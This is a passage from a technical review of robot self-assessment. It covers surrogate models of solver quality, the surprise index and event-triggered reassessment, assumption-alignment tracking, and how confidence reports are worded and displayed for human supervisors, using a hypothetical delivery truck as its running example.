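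Oddly, a planner can also get a better score by being less consistent. In the worked example, doubling the candidate's standard deviation from 200 to 400 makes the two distributions overlap more, which raises the score from 0.54 to 0.61. If the candidate averaged 1,040 points, slightly better than the reference, the same doubling would raise its score from 1.02 to 1.08. Israelsen and colleagues write that extra variation in a weak planner's results brings an additional penalty, but this is true only in some cases.

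### How much the surrogate needs to know

The idea of predicting a solver's results comes from empirical hardness models, which estimate how long an algorithm will take on a particular problem. Leyton-Brown, Nudelman and Shoham developed them in *Empirical Hardness Models* for problems where running times can differ by orders of magnitude even at the same problem size. Their case study was a type of auction in which people bid for bundles of goods and a computer has to find the most valuable set of compatible bids. The method is to choose an algorithm and a source of problems, identify features that are quick to compute, record running times on many examples, and fit a model to the results.

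These models normally predict running time, whereas the truck's surrogate predicts the quality of a result. The auction researchers mention solution quality as an alternative for algorithms that may never prove they have found the best answer, but they concentrate on time as the most natural measure. *Algorithm Runtime Prediction* (2012) uses the broader term "empirical performance models", which includes solver quality because it also covers predictions of an algorithm's probability of success or the quality it reaches in a fixed time.

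Predictions of a solver's running time can be accurate. *Understanding the Empirical Hardness of NP-Complete Problems* (Leyton-Brown, Hoos and colleagues, 2014) reviews more than a decade of work on dozens of solvers. For one solver of logic puzzles, predictions were typically off by a factor of about two on a varied set of random problems, and by a factor of three to four on a uniformly hard set, where running times differed more than a hundredfold. A program called SATzilla chose the solver with the shortest predicted running time for each problem and won several medals in international competitions.

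Those results depended on good features. The review emphasizes finding them more than choosing a learning algorithm, and reports using 138 features for logic problems. Some of the most informative features came from briefly running a simple search on the problem and recording how far it got.

The truck's surrogate had two inputs, the number of junctions and the probability that the truck goes where it steers. Israelsen and colleagues generated 500 random networks with 8 to 35 junctions and kept 341. They dropped the rest because the roads were too densely connected for people to take in easily or the truck started too close to its destination or to the gang. They then trained two small neural networks to predict the mean and the spread of the rewards. They acknowledge that the connections between roads and the starting distances probably matter too, and that the prediction error was rather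 high. They argue that this error is less critical because solver quality compares two distributions that often differ considerably.

This defence would be stronger if the score were used only to rank planners. Rough predictions were enough for SATzilla because they only had to separate fast solvers from slow ones. But solver quality measures the distance from the predicted reference, so an error in the prediction directly affects the score.

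The surrogate has only two inputs, so it predicts the same result for every 20-junction map on which the truck steers equally well, whether the map has many escape routes or a single bridge. Suppose it predicts an average of 300 points for a map that the single bridge makes so hard that even the trusted solver would average −500. A candidate that matches the trusted solver should score 1, but if both standard deviations are 800 and the reward range is 4,000, it scores 0.63. The dispatcher would then blame the planner for the difficulty of the roads, the confusion that solver quality is supposed to prevent.

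One of the paper's checks may show this. Israelsen and colleagues plotted the outcome and solver quality scores for the 341 networks and found that deliveries succeeded more often where both scores were high. They had finished the formulas before making the plot, so they had not tuned the scores to fit it. But by their account the trusted solver planned these deliveries, and a planner compared with itself should always score 1. If the solver quality scores came from those plans, they varied because the surrogate was wrong about particular maps, and they predicted success because they were higher on easy maps. Adding features such as the number of escape routes, or the result of a brief search on the new map, should help the surrogate distinguish hard maps from easy ones.

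### Maps unlike the training maps

Better features do not guarantee good predictions on unfamiliar tasks. Leyton-Brown, Nudelman and Shoham stress that a model describes one algorithm on one source of problems and may not carry over to others. For instance, the method had its clearest success on the 45-junction map, but the truck's surrogate was trained on maps with 8 to 35 junctions, so its predictions would have been least reliable there.

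The type of model used as the surrogate affects how it fails. The 2014 review reports that regression on combinations of features occasionally made catastrophic errors on very mixed sets of problems. Random forests, which average many decision trees, did better, partly because they never predict a value beyond the extremes in their training data. For the truck, this limit would prevent absurd predictions, but it would also stop the surrogate from predicting that a new city is harder than any training map.

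Some patterns learned on small problems also hold on larger ones. In one test from the review, a decision tree with only two questions was trained on logic problems with 100 variables to predict whether a problem had a solution. It was right more than 65 per cent of the time on problems with up to 600 variables, and its accuracy showed no sign of falling as the problems grew. However, the same random generator produced all the problems, so the larger ones differed only in size.

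*Divergent Paths* (2026) tests separately how well a predictor handles a new solver and a new kind of task. It trained the predictor on records of language-model agents at work to predict their outcomes, then scored how well it ranked runs, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. For agents built on a language model missing from the training data, the score rose from 0.795 to 0.835 when the training data covered two other language models instead of one. On unfamiliar benchmarks, the predictor did no better than an untrained version, however many benchmarks it had learned from. The setting is far from road networks, but the result suggests that designers should worry more about new kinds of delivery than about a change of planner.

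In 2018 Israelsen and colleagues recommended that the surrogate also estimate its own uncertainty, to indicate where its predictions can be trusted. The standard deviation it already predicts describes only how much the trusted solver's rewards vary from run to run, so the surrogate could predict a narrow spread without any basis on a map unlike any in its training data. In 2024 the researchers suggested Gaussian processes or Bayesian neural networks, whose uncertainty can grow as a task moves away from the training data. A truck with such a surrogate could report that it has no reliable reference for a new city, or send the map back to the depot for the trusted solver to plan in full.

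## Checking the world model and updating confidence during the task

The truck's software calculates outcome assessment and solver quality before departure, using simulations that assume the world model will stay accurate for the whole run. Conlon and colleagues list several reasons why these forecasts can become outdated, including changes in the surroundings or the task and encounters with other agents.

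*Dynamic Task Update Benchmark (DTU-Bench)* (2026) tested 13 configurations of vision-language-action models, which are neural networks that turn camera images and written instructions into robot movements. The robots were often much less likely to achieve a goal if they received it after starting another task than if they had it from the start. For one model, OpenVLA-OFT, the gap was 96.7 percentage points on compound goals. A dispatcher who redirects the truck halfway therefore needs a forecast that starts from the truck's present situation.

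A forecast also becomes outdated when nothing has changed and the model is right, because some of what was uncertain at the start becomes known during the run. If the truck had an 80 per cent chance of delivery at the start, it is almost certain to deliver once it has passed the only junction where the gang could catch it.

An updated forecast is useful only if someone can still act on it. The dispatcher in the earlier examples decides before departure, so suppose a supervisor can recall the truck or drive it remotely after it leaves.

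### The surprise index

To measure model quality, Conlon and colleagues use the surprise index, which dates from 1970s research on medical diagnosis. It is the total probability that the model gave to outcomes less likely than the one observed:

$$SI(e) = \sum_{e' :\, P(e') < P(e)} P(e').$$

Suppose the truck's model predicts which of four sectors the gang will be in after ten minutes:

| Sector where the gang appears | Predicted probability | Surprise index |
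|---|---|---|
| North | 0.50 | 0.30 + 0.15 + 0.05 = 0.50 |
| East | 0.30 | 0.15 + 0.05 = 0.20 |
| South | 0.15 | 0.05 |
| West | 0.05 | 0 |

The name is misleading, because a low index means a surprising observation. The definition also gives odd results in extreme cases. If the model gives all four sectors the same probability, the index is 0 wherever the gang appears, because no sector is less likely than another. The index is also 0 when the model is certain of an outcome and that outcome occurs. Both problems disappear if the sum also includes the probabilities of the observed outcome and any others equally likely, which is how statisticians calculate a p-value. The four sectors would then score 1, 0.5, 0.2 and 0.05.

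These problems do not arise when the quantity is continuous and normally distributed. The index is the probability of a value at least as far from the predicted mean as the observed one. If the model predicts that the truck will have covered 8 kilometres, with a standard deviation of 0.5, the index is 0.32 at 7.5 kilometres, about 0.05 at 7 and 0.003 at 6.5.

Ratheesh, Dagan and colleagues (2023), in *Using Surprise Index for Competency Assessment in Autonomous Decision-Making*, extended this to many measurements at once. If $y$ is the list of measurements, $\mu$ their predicted means and $\Sigma$ their predicted covariance, then

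$$\epsilon = (y-\mu)^T \Sigma^{-1} (y-\mu), \qquad SI = 1 - F_{\chi^2}(\epsilon),$$

where $F_{\chi^2}$ is the cumulative chi-square distribution with as many degrees of freedom as there are measured values. Engineers use the same distribution to check Kalman filters. The joint index can reveal an error that no single measurement shows. Suppose ten independent measurements are each 1.5 standard deviations from their predictions. Each has an index of 0.13, which is unremarkable, but the joint index is 0.013.

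When the model is correct, the index of a continuous measurement is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, so it averages 0.5. Ratheesh and colleagues confirmed this in 100 simulated spacecraft runs. When they changed the true sensor noise without changing the model, the index went to 0 if there was more noise than the model assumed and to 1 if there was less. An index that stays close to 1 therefore indicates that the model's predictions are too vague, although Conlon and colleagues interpret values near 1 as close agreement between model and reality.

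Ratheesh and colleagues also applied the index to a learned policy that keeps a spacecraft in orbit. The policy had no model of the spacecraft's dynamics, so they compared its flights with a separate reference model. The average index stayed near 0.5 while the spacecraft followed the expected orbit and dropped when it drifted away. The calculation inverts a covariance matrix covering every measurement so far, and they kept it manageable by using only 100 measurements per orbit.

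### From a surprising observation to a new report

Conlon and colleagues use a cheaper version. At each time step $t$, software calculates a separate index for each variable that the designer has chosen to monitor, and model quality is the lowest of them:

$$\mathrm{MQA}_t = \min_{i} SI(s_{t,i},\, \pi_{t,i}).$$

Here $s_{t,i}$ is the observed value of variable $i$ and $\pi_{t,i}$ is its predicted distribution. Because the lowest value is used, one badly predicted variable is enough to lower model quality. But treating the variables separately misses unlikely combinations. For example, the truck's distance and fuel use may each be within their normal range, even if the model implies that it would almost never go that far on so little fuel.

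Model quality acts as the trigger in an algorithm called event-triggered generalized outcome assessment. Before the task, the algorithm works as follows:

1. It takes the world model, the task, the competence standards, the monitored variables and a threshold $\delta$.
2. It simulates the task from the starting state, which gives a predicted distribution for every time step.
3. It stores these predictions.
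4. It calculates the outcome score from them.
5. It reports the score to the supervisor.

During the task, it repeats these steps:

6. It receives an observation of the current state.
7. It retrieves the stored prediction for that time step.
8. It calculates model quality.
9. If model quality is below $\delta$, it simulates the rest of the task from the current state, replaces the stored predictions, recalculates the outcome score and reports it.
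10. Otherwise it leaves the forecast alone and waits for the next observation.

In the pseudocode that Conlon and colleagues published in 2023, the trigger fires when the index is "at or below" the threshold, whereas their text and the 2024 version use "below". This makes no difference for continuous measurements, but it can for discrete ones. With a threshold of 0.05, the 2024 rule would trigger a new forecast only if the gang appeared in the west, to which the model assigns a probability of 5 per cent. The 2023 pseudocode would also trigger one if the gang appeared in the south, raising the total probability of a new forecast under the model to 20 per cent.

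### Tests in simulation and on a live robot

The 2023 paper tested the algorithm on the simulated cargo robot that chose among three goals by their outcome scores. This time the craters and dust zones moved at the tenth time step without the robot's knowledge. The robot monitored how many of each were visible within ten squares, with a threshold of 0.05, and could switch goals after a new assessment. Over 100 attempts, it made significantly more deliveries than a robot that assessed the goals only at the start. When the maps did not change, the two robots did equally well.

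In a second test, the researchers added obstacles partway through an easy task and later removed them, or did the reverse. Reported confidence fell when the task became harder and rose when it became easier. A rise in confidence could let a supervisor hand control back to the robot, but a monitor that only detects failures would not report one.

For the 2024 paper, a wheeled robot followed a fixed route, first in simulation and then in a laboratory. The software checked its position in three dimensions once a second. The researchers ran 20 trials in each of three conditions and averaged model quality over each trial:

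| Condition | Simulated robot | Live robot |
|---|---|---|
| World model includes the rough ground | 0.88 | 0.91 |
| World model omits the rough ground | 0.16 | 0.60 |
| World model omits an obstacle blocking the route | 0.08 | 0.26 |

In the simulation, the rough ground halved the robot's speed and made its movement erratic. On the live robot's route, sandbags served as rough ground and a cardboard box as the obstacle. Model quality clearly distinguished the three conditions in both settings, though the live robot's response to the sandbags was much weaker.

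Conlon and colleagues also tested seven thresholds from 0 to 1 by running the simulated robot over rough ground and then up to a wall. Higher thresholds led to more reassessments, which brought the reported confidence closer to the "ground truth" but took more computing time. The threshold had a correlation of −0.75 with error and 0.86 with computing time. A model quality check took 0.003 seconds, while a new outcome assessment took 46 seconds on average, because it ran a detailed simulator ten times.

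The "ground truth" in this experiment was the outcome score from reassessing periodically with the same world model. The error therefore measures how closely the triggered reports matched continual reassessment, and not how often the robot succeeded. The researchers also left assessment time out of the robot's 60-second limit. (Their printed outcome formula again lacks its logarithm, which would keep every score at 0.5 or above, yet the reported scores fell almost to zero at the wall.)

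In ten live demonstrations, somebody placed a box in the robot's path and the robot stopped. Low model quality triggered a new assessment, and the robot reported "very bad confidence" in finishing within 100 seconds. The supervisor drove it around the box and returned control. The robot then reported "very good confidence" and finished the route. The supervisor was the paper's first author, so the demonstrations show that the parts work together but provide little evidence about other people's decisions.

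### False triggers and the choice of threshold

Even a perfect world model will produce surprising observations by chance. For a continuous variable, the index falls below 0.05 on 5 per cent of steps. If the truck monitors three independent variables, the chance that at least one falls below the threshold is

$$1 - 0.95^3 \approx 0.14.$$

About 14 per cent of steps would therefore trigger an unnecessary reassessment. A 60-second drive with one check a second would have between eight and nine of these reassessments on average. At 46 seconds each, they would take more than six minutes to compute.

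The robot's results suggest that it avoided this problem by making vague predictions. If its world model had predicted the spread of positions correctly, each variable's index would have averaged 0.5, and the lowest of the three could not have averaged more. The actual averages were 0.88 and 0.91, so the robot stayed much closer to its predicted positions than the predicted spread implied. In the threshold tests, the researchers set a minimum of 1 metre on the predicted spread so that tiny deviations would not look extraordinary if the model was overconfident. With that minimum, crossing a threshold of 0.05 takes an error of about 2 metres, a large error in a test area of 4 by 10 metres. This may be why thresholds near zero worked well in these experiments, and a robot with sharper predictions could need a different threshold.

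A designer can also reduce false triggers by lowering the threshold. With three independent variables, a threshold of 0.017 keeps the overall rate at 5 per cent. The designer can instead require two of the three variables to fall below 0.05, which happens by chance on 0.7 per cent of steps. This rule misses faults that affect only one variable, such as a slow fuel leak.

*Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (2025) tested a similar requirement on robots controlled by learned policies. Its monitor, FIPER, predicts failure only if the robot's observations are unfamiliar and its choice of actions is unusually uncertain. This rule gave far fewer false alarms than a looser rule that requires only one of these signals, and it still predicted 91 per cent of failures. The paper recommends the looser rule when failures could injure people or damage expensive equipment, because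 it catches more failures and does so sooner.

False triggers can also come from perception. *Bridging Learned Visual Perception and Symbolic Belief-Space Planning via Probabilistic Grounding* (2026) reports that vision-language models can interpret consecutive images in drastically different ways, so comparing expected and observed states can cause constant replanning. The paper's robot instead keeps probabilities over the possible states and replans when they no longer fit those the current plan was based on.

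Software can also add up evidence over time instead of reacting to a single step. *Active inference as a unified model of collision avoidance behavior* (2025) describes human drivers this way. In its model, a driver adjusts a plan slightly at each step and replaces it completely once accumulated surprise passes a threshold. Surprise here measures how undesirable the expected outcome is, so an unexpected but harmless event adds little. A truck could track both unexpectedness and undesirability, since the supervisor mainly needs to hear about errors that affect the delivery.

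Conlon and colleagues suggest setting the threshold according to the mission. They would make a Mars rover more sensitive than a food delivery robot in San Francisco, because needless reassessments would delay the delivery robot.

### Whether a new simulation repairs the forecast

Low model quality means that the world model has made a bad prediction. The algorithm responds by simulating the rest of the task, but the new forecast repeats the error unless something has corrected the model first.

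Suppose the truck has to cover 20 kilometres in 30 minutes, and its model assumes a speed of 1 kilometre a minute. Mud on the road halves its speed. After four minutes it has covered 2 kilometres instead of 4, which triggers a new simulation. The simulation starts from the correct position but still assumes full speed, so it predicts another 18 minutes and an arrival at minute 22. In general, a forecast made after $t$ minutes predicts a total of

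$$t + \left(20 - \frac{t}{2}\right) = 20 + \frac{t}{2}$$

minutes. It will not predict a late arrival until 20 minutes have passed. If the software had corrected the speed at minute four, it would have predicted the true total of 40 minutes at once.

A new simulation helps when the model is sound and the truck has had bad luck, such as a single long wait at a level crossing. But if triggers recur because observations keep contradicting predictions made only a minute earlier, the model itself probably needs correcting.

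In the 2024 tests of outcome assessment, the simulated robot could sense the rough ground and the wall, and it added them to its world model before simulating again. The live robot recognised obstacles by printed markers attached to them. These experiments show that a new forecast works when the robot can identify what has changed, but they did not test reassessment with an uncorrected world model. Conlon and colleagues acknowledge that a sensor may detect an obstacle without revealing what it is, since a concrete block and a cardboard box can be the same size but only the box is easy to drive over. They suggest that the supervisor could supply the missing information.

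The right correction depends on the cause. If mud is slowing the truck, the model needs a new value for an existing parameter, the truck's speed. If the gang has started using boats and the model has no rivers, changing parameters will not be enough. After a mismatch, the agent in *EMPIRIC* (2026) can update its estimates of the model's parameters or edit the simulator's program, and it can also revise its plan or gather more information. For example, if its model treats two blocks as glued together but lifting one leaves the other behind, the agent has evidence that its model of the glue is wrong.

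Other recent systems make only some of these corrections. The robot in *When to Trust Imagination* (2026) continues with its plan while its predictions match what it observes, and replans when they don't. The survey *World Models for Embodied Intelligence* (2026) contrasts such methods with Feedback World Model, which corrects the predictor, rather than the plan, by feeding each observed state back into it. Replanning alone would not help the truck in the mud much, because the planner would still compare routes using the wrong speed.

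Some errors take effect only later in a simulated run. *Lucid Dreaming for World Models* (2026) attaches a trust value to imagined steps. In one test using the game Crafter, lava appeared in the real game from the second step but never in the model's prediction. By the sixth step, the trust value for that prediction had fallen to 0.16, compared with 0.42 for predictions that started in calm scenes. A new forecast could include a value like this to show the supervisor how far ahead she should believe it.

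### Tracking the planner's assumptions

Assumption-alignment tracking, developed mainly at Brigham Young University, corrects the forecast without repairing the model. In *Robot Proficiency Self-Assessment Using Assumption-Alignment Tracking*, Cao, Gautam and colleagues (2023) start from the planner's estimate of the remaining time and adjust it based on what happened in earlier runs under similar conditions.

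The designer lists the assumptions behind the robot's decision-making algorithms and writes a small program, called an alignment checker, to test each one. A checker might test whether the camera image is clear, whether the robot moves straight when it should, or whether the map stays consistent. Progress checkers measure how the task is going, for example by average speed or the share of the distance covered. They can reveal problems with assumptions the designer missed.

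At any moment, the checkers' results form a list of numbers. The software finds the moments in past runs with the most similar lists. For each, it knows the ratio $\eta$ of the time the robot still needed to the time the planner had estimated. If $t$ is the time elapsed and $C$ is the planner's present estimate of the time remaining, each past moment predicts a total time of

$$t + C\eta.$$

Suppose the truck has driven for 6 minutes, the planner estimates 20 more, and the limit is 30. Three similar past moments have ratios of 1.0, 1.1 and 1.5, and the software weights them by similarity at 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. The predicted totals are 26, 28 and 36 minutes. The first two meet the limit, so the estimated chance of success is 0.8. For the truck in the mud, past muddy runs would give a ratio of about 2 and a predicted total of $4 + 18 \times 2 = 40$ minutes, which is correct.

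One of Israelsen and colleagues' objections to checking assumptions is that a broken assumption may not affect the result. This method answers that objection by using past runs to determine how much each pattern of violations matters. Their other objection, the amount of work involved, still applies. For one simulated robot, the decision-making algorithms took about 1,100 lines of code and the tracking took more than 2,700. Checking only the sensor assumptions worked nearly as well for that robot, but the researchers who tested it do not expect the same subset to be best for other robots.

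Cao and colleagues tested the method on two simulated robots navigating mazes and on a robot arm arranging nine blocks within 300 seconds. For the first maze robot, they trained the predictor on two mazes and tested it on two others, with varying camera and wheel faults. The robot took longer when the checkers detected more violations per unit of time, with correlations between 0.78 and 0.89. In all three cases, the predictions distinguished successes from failures well by the halfway point. For the first maze robot and the arm, alignment checkers made this distinction much earlier than progress checkers, because an overhead camera let them test many assumptions at once.

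The researchers then suddenly added camera noise 60 seconds into a run. The alignment checkers lowered the predicted chance of success immediately, but the progress checkers took much longer because the robot had done well until then.

Alignment checkers failed in two other tests. In one, wheel damage more than twice as severe as any in the training data made the robot drive in circles. The checkers detected the violations, but the predicted chance of success stayed high for a long time because even the most similar past runs involved milder damage. In the other, a person moved each block just before the arm could grasp it. The checker for unexpected movement malfunctioned, so the alignment checkers predicted success. Progress checkers predicted failure within 30 to 40 seconds, though they were slow to recover after the person stopped.

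These results favour using both kinds of checker. Judging progress also requires information about time. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) gives its video-based monitor the elapsed time and the time limit, because a slow robot and a stalled one can look alike.

Cao and colleagues classify FaMSeC's measures as progress checkers, but that label does not fit Conlon and colleagues' model quality, which tests whether predictions match observations. Model quality could serve as another alignment checker, and it would need no list of assumptions. Conlon and colleagues also point out that methods that learn from failures need examples of failure, which may be hard to obtain. Newer monitors need such examples too. In *ReAP*, Liu, Qing and colleagues (2026) train a detector on successful and failed runs to estimate the current risk, and a second program to predict the risk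 that a proposed action would create. That prediction could warn the supervisor before the robot acts.

### Assessing the assessment

The wheel-damage test shows why a supervisor might want to know how far to believe the prediction itself. Cao, Crandall and Goodrich (2023), in *Improving Robot Proficiency Self-Assessment via Meta-Assessment*, call the original prediction of success or failure the first-level assessment. They add a second-level assessment, which estimates the probability that the first is correct from four quantities:

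- the average distance between the present checker results and the most similar ones in the training data;
- the probability that the first level gives to its predicted outcome;
- the time elapsed as a share of the predicted total;
- the share of the task completed.

The first quantity should be large in a case like the wheel damage, where no past run is very similar. The researchers trained a random forest to predict when the first level would be right, then tested it on separate data. They measured discrimination and calibration error. Discrimination is the chance that a randomly chosen positive case scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Calibration error is the average gap between predicted probabilities and actual frequencies.

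| Assessment | Maze robot, discrimination | Maze robot, calibration error | Robot arm, discrimination | Robot arm, calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First level | 0.916 | 9.2% | 0.774 | 24.4% |
| First level with the extra training data | 0.985 | 3.9% | 0.886 | 17.1% |
| Second level | 0.939 | 0.7% | 0.948 | 2.6% |

The row with extra data matters because the second level needs its own training set, which the designers could have used to improve the first level instead. For the maze robot, training the first level on the extra data gave the best discrimination, but the second level had the lower calibration error. Platt calibration, a standard correction that rescales the first level's probabilities, matched the second level's error of 0.7 per cent for this robot but did not improve discrimination.

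The two discrimination scores also measure different abilities. The first level's score measures how well it separates successful runs from failed ones, while the second level's measures how well it separates correct predictions from incorrect ones, so the rise from 0.774 to 0.948 does not mean the arm became that much better at predicting success. The arm's 13,844 samples were moments from only about 60 runs, and moments within a run resemble one another.

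Cao and colleagues leave open how to combine the levels, but one way is simple when there are only two possible outcomes. If the first level predicts success and the second gives that prediction a 30 per cent chance of being correct, the supervisor should put the probability of failure at 70 per cent.

The second level still depends on past data, and the researchers did not repeat the sudden-change tests with it. *World Models for Embodied Intelligence* describes a classifier that handles unfamiliar conditions more directly. It sorts an inspection robot's situation into success, known failure or a case unlike its training data. If the case is unlike the training data, a supervisor would have good reason to take over or slow the robot down, whatever the predicted chance of success.

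### Reassessing at fixed intervals

The simplest alternative to a trigger is to reassess at fixed intervals. Conlon and colleagues object that this wastes computing power when nothing has changed. With their detailed simulator, a new outcome assessment after each of 60 checks would take about 46 minutes in total. Two assessments during the drive would take a minute and a half, less than a badly chosen trigger might use. However, a wall that appeared just after the first assessment would go unreported until the second.

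A timer has one advantage, which is that it can prompt an update after an event that is important but not surprising. In the four-sector example, suppose the truck's chance of delivery is 100 per cent if the gang is in the north, 50 per cent if it is in the east, 80 per cent in the south and 60 per cent in the west. Weighted by the probability of each sector, the forecast at departure is 80 per cent. If the gang then appears in the east, the surprise index is 0.2, which is too high to trigger an update at a threshold of 0.05. Monitoring the model's quality could not reveal the change, because the model was right. The supervisor therefore still sees 80 per cent, although the chance has dropped to 50.

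A timed reassessment would correct the figure. If the software stored complete simulated runs, it could also correct it without new simulations, by counting successes among the stored runs in which the gang was in the east at that time. Using both the trigger and a maximum interval between assessments would cover surprising events and ordinary ones that change the odds.

The timing of the scheduled checks may affect their quality. *Confidence Calibration in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2025) examined robots' confidence at each stage of a task over 500 trials and found that the estimates were better towards the middle. A robot cannot know exactly when it is halfway because it does not know when it will finish, but the paper suggests estimating progress from elapsed time or completed subgoals.

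## Putting the assessment into words and displays

After a reassessment, the truck's software has a new score, perhaps 0.6, but the supervisor needs a message she can act on. The designer chooses the form of that message (a number, a label, a sentence or a panel), how many factors it covers, and when the supervisor sees it. Israelsen and Ahmed let designers map each factor onto any scale, so a number or a word has no fixed meaning until somebody defines it.

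### One ratio, two labels

Conlon and colleagues used the same five labels in 2022 and 2024, from "very bad" to "very good", but set the boundaries in different places. Their scores ran from −1 to 1 in 2022 and from 0 to 1 in 2024. Converting both to the partial-moment ratio makes them comparable:

| Label | 2022 score | 2022 ratio | 2024 score | 2024 ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very bad | −1 to −0.75 | below 0.14 | 0 to 0.25 | below 0.33 |
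| Bad | −0.75 to −0.25 | 0.14 to 0.60 | 0.25 to 0.4 | 0.33 to 0.67 |
| Fair | −0.25 to 0.25 | 0.60 to 1.67 | 0.4 to 0.6 | 0.67 to 1.5 |
| Good | 0.25 to 0.75 | 1.67 to 7 | 0.6 to 0.75 | 1.5 to 3 |
| Very good | 0.75 to 1 | above 7 | 0.75 to 1 | above 3 |

The conversion uses the corrected outcome formula instead of the ones that Conlon and colleagues printed.

The 2022 boundaries label a ratio of 4 "good" and a ratio of 0.25 "bad", while the 2024 boundaries label them "very good" and "very bad". If success and failure are the only outcomes, a ratio of 4 means an 80 per cent chance of success, so the truck's report could improve from "good" to "very good" while that chance stayed the same. Neither set of labels would help a dispatcher who accepts at most one theft in ten runs, because she would need a boundary at a 90 per cent chance of success, which falls inside "very good" in both.

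The 2022 study also gave participants a description of each label, and these descriptions can mislead. "Fair" was described as an equal chance of exceeding or falling short of the user's expectations. With a standard of 100 points, the truck's fast route scores 0.14, which is labelled "fair", even though the truck meets the standard on four runs in five. The score is low because the failures are large, but the description covers only how often the truck succeeds or fails.

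One advantage of words is that they don't suggest more precision than the evidence supports. The 2024 robot based each outcome score on ten simulated runs. If eight succeed, the success rate under the robot's model could plausibly be from 49 to 94 per cent, so "80 per cent" would look much too exact. But a single label also hides this uncertainty, because the range covers "fair", "good" and "very good".

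A scale also needs a way to express ignorance. Burghouts, Huizing and Neerincx (2020), in *Robotic self-assessment of competence*, used images recorded by a robot whose task was to find people in an office building. Their software compares each new place with places the robot has already seen. If it finds nothing similar, it asks a person whether the robot is competent there. Otherwise it gives a value between −1 and 1, which is positive if the robot did well in the most similar place. The robot did well in corridors and badly in lab rooms, where furniture hid people. A value near zero on this scale means the place is unfamiliar, whereas zero on the 2022 Colorado scale means predicted gains and shortfalls balance. A supervisor who confused the two might think the truck had reasonable prospects in an unfamiliar city.

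### How people read probability words and numbers

People can attach very different odds to the same phrase, even when they chose it together. In 1951 a US intelligence estimate called an attack on Yugoslavia a "serious possibility". Sherman Kent, who had worked on the estimate, later asked the colleagues who had agreed on the phrase what odds they had meant. He recalled in *Words of Estimative Probability* (1964) that their answers ranged from 20 to 80 per cent.

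Defining the words does not ensure that readers interpret them as intended. In *Improving Communication of Uncertainty in the Reports of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change* (2009), Budescu, Broomell and Por tested the panel's vocabulary, in which "very likely" means a chance above 90 per cent. Readers took such terms to mean chances closer to 50 per cent than the panel intended, even when they had the definitions. Putting the numerical range beside the word in each sentence brought their estimates closer to the intended meaning. Participants in the 2022 Colorado study read the label descriptions and took a quiz beforehand, but the reports showed only the label.

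Wording can also affect a decision without changing the probability people have in mind. *The Directionality of Verbal Probability Expressions* (Teigen and Brun, 1999) described a medical treatment either as having "some possibility" of helping or as "quite uncertain" to help. People assigned the two phrases similar probabilities, but were much more willing to recommend the treatment after reading the positive one. A designer could therefore make a dispatcher more willing to approve a run by replacing "doubtful" with "possible".

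Numbers avoid some of this ambiguity, but people can misread them too. Gigerenzer and colleagues (2005), in *A 30% Chance of Rain Tomorrow*, asked people in five cities what that forecast meant. Most New Yorkers correctly answered that it would rain on 30 per cent of days like tomorrow. In Amsterdam, Athens, Berlin and Milan, the most common answer was that it would rain for 30 per cent of the time tomorrow. A dispatcher could similarly take "80 per cent confidence" to mean that 80 per cent of the doughnuts will arrive. "About 80 runs in 100 like this one arrive on time" is harder to misread.

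None of these studies involved robots, but the dispatcher also has to interpret a forecast of a single event. Their findings support giving her a number, explaining what it counts, and adding a verbal label only alongside the number.

### Panels and the number of factors

An aircraft's annunciator panel is a group of labelled lights that indicate the condition of individual systems. In 2015, Hutchins and colleagues designed the Trust Annunciator Panel, which applied this idea to their hand-coded self-confidence values. Separate indicators for sensing, planning and action could show an operator whether to suspect the sensors or the route planner.

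The interface for Conlon and colleagues' 2024 live demonstrations had three panels. The left panel showed the robot's position, orientation, next waypoint and mission time, along with controls for planning a route and switching between autonomous and manual driving. The centre panel showed a map. The right panel showed labels for outcome assessment and model quality, with buttons for setting the outcome threshold and requesting a new report. The supervisor could therefore change the threshold and see how the robot's confidence changed.

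Showing the two factors side by side tells her when a good forecast rests on a doubtful model, but using the same words for both can confuse her. Suppose the designers apply the 2024 boundaries to model quality, and the truck monitors three independent, continuous variables with a perfectly accurate model. Model quality is the lowest of three surprise indices, so it falls below 0.25 on

$$1 - 0.75^3 \approx 0.58,$$

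or 58 per cent, of checks. The panel would show "very bad" more than half the time although nothing was wrong. Model quality needs its own boundaries, or a plain message such as "observations match the forecast".

A display can also include history. McGuirl and Sarter's (2006) "confidence trend display" showed pilots a decision aid's current confidence and how it had changed. If the truck's forecast is sound, a 60 per cent chance of delivery is the same whatever the figure was a minute ago, but a sudden drop from 90 gives the supervisor a reason to look for the cause while she can still do something about it.

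The best medium depends on the message. *Metrics for Robot Proficiency Self-assessment and Communication of Proficiency in Human-robot Teams* (Norton, Admoni and colleagues) recommends sound for short messages that need an immediate response, and a screen for complex or spatial information that people may want to consult again. For example, a truck could announce aloud that it will be late and show the reasons on the map.

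### Robots that answer questions

A designer can let the user ask for information instead of deciding in advance how much to include. Frasca, Thielstrom and colleagues (2020), in *Can You Do This?*, demonstrated this with Nao, a small humanoid robot. Before the task, a person asked whether it knew how to dance, how it would do so, and how likely it was to succeed. The robot listed seven arm and head movements and gave a probability of 0.9. Partway through, the person paused the dance, and the robot named its previous, current and next steps. Afterwards it put the probability at 0.91667.

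The last figure shows how a number can imply too much precision. The researchers had set the initial 0.9 by hand, and the robot had since danced once. Frasca and colleagues don't give the rule for updating it, but the result fits an average in which 0.9 counts as five earlier attempts:

$$\frac{5 \times 0.9 + 1}{6} = 0.91667.$$

"About 0.9" would have conveyed everything the robot had learned.

In this version, the only self-assessment the robot could give was its probability of completing the task, which took no account of its surroundings. If a task had no record of its own, the software multiplied the probabilities of its steps, assuming 0.5 for any basic action the robot had never tried. Asked about its chances in the middle of the dance, the robot would still have answered 0.9, because the calculation included steps already completed. The researchers chose the most general level of detail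 for answers about progress, so a robot opening a door on its way to a break room would report that it was "going to the break room".

*A Framework for Robot Self-Assessment of Expected Task Performance* (Frasca and Scheutz, 2022) added answers about how long a task will take and where it is most likely to fail. The robot records how often each basic action succeeds when its preconditions hold, and how long the action takes. For a fixed sequence of actions, the chance of success is the product of the chances for each action, and the expected time for a complete run is the sum of the times for each action.

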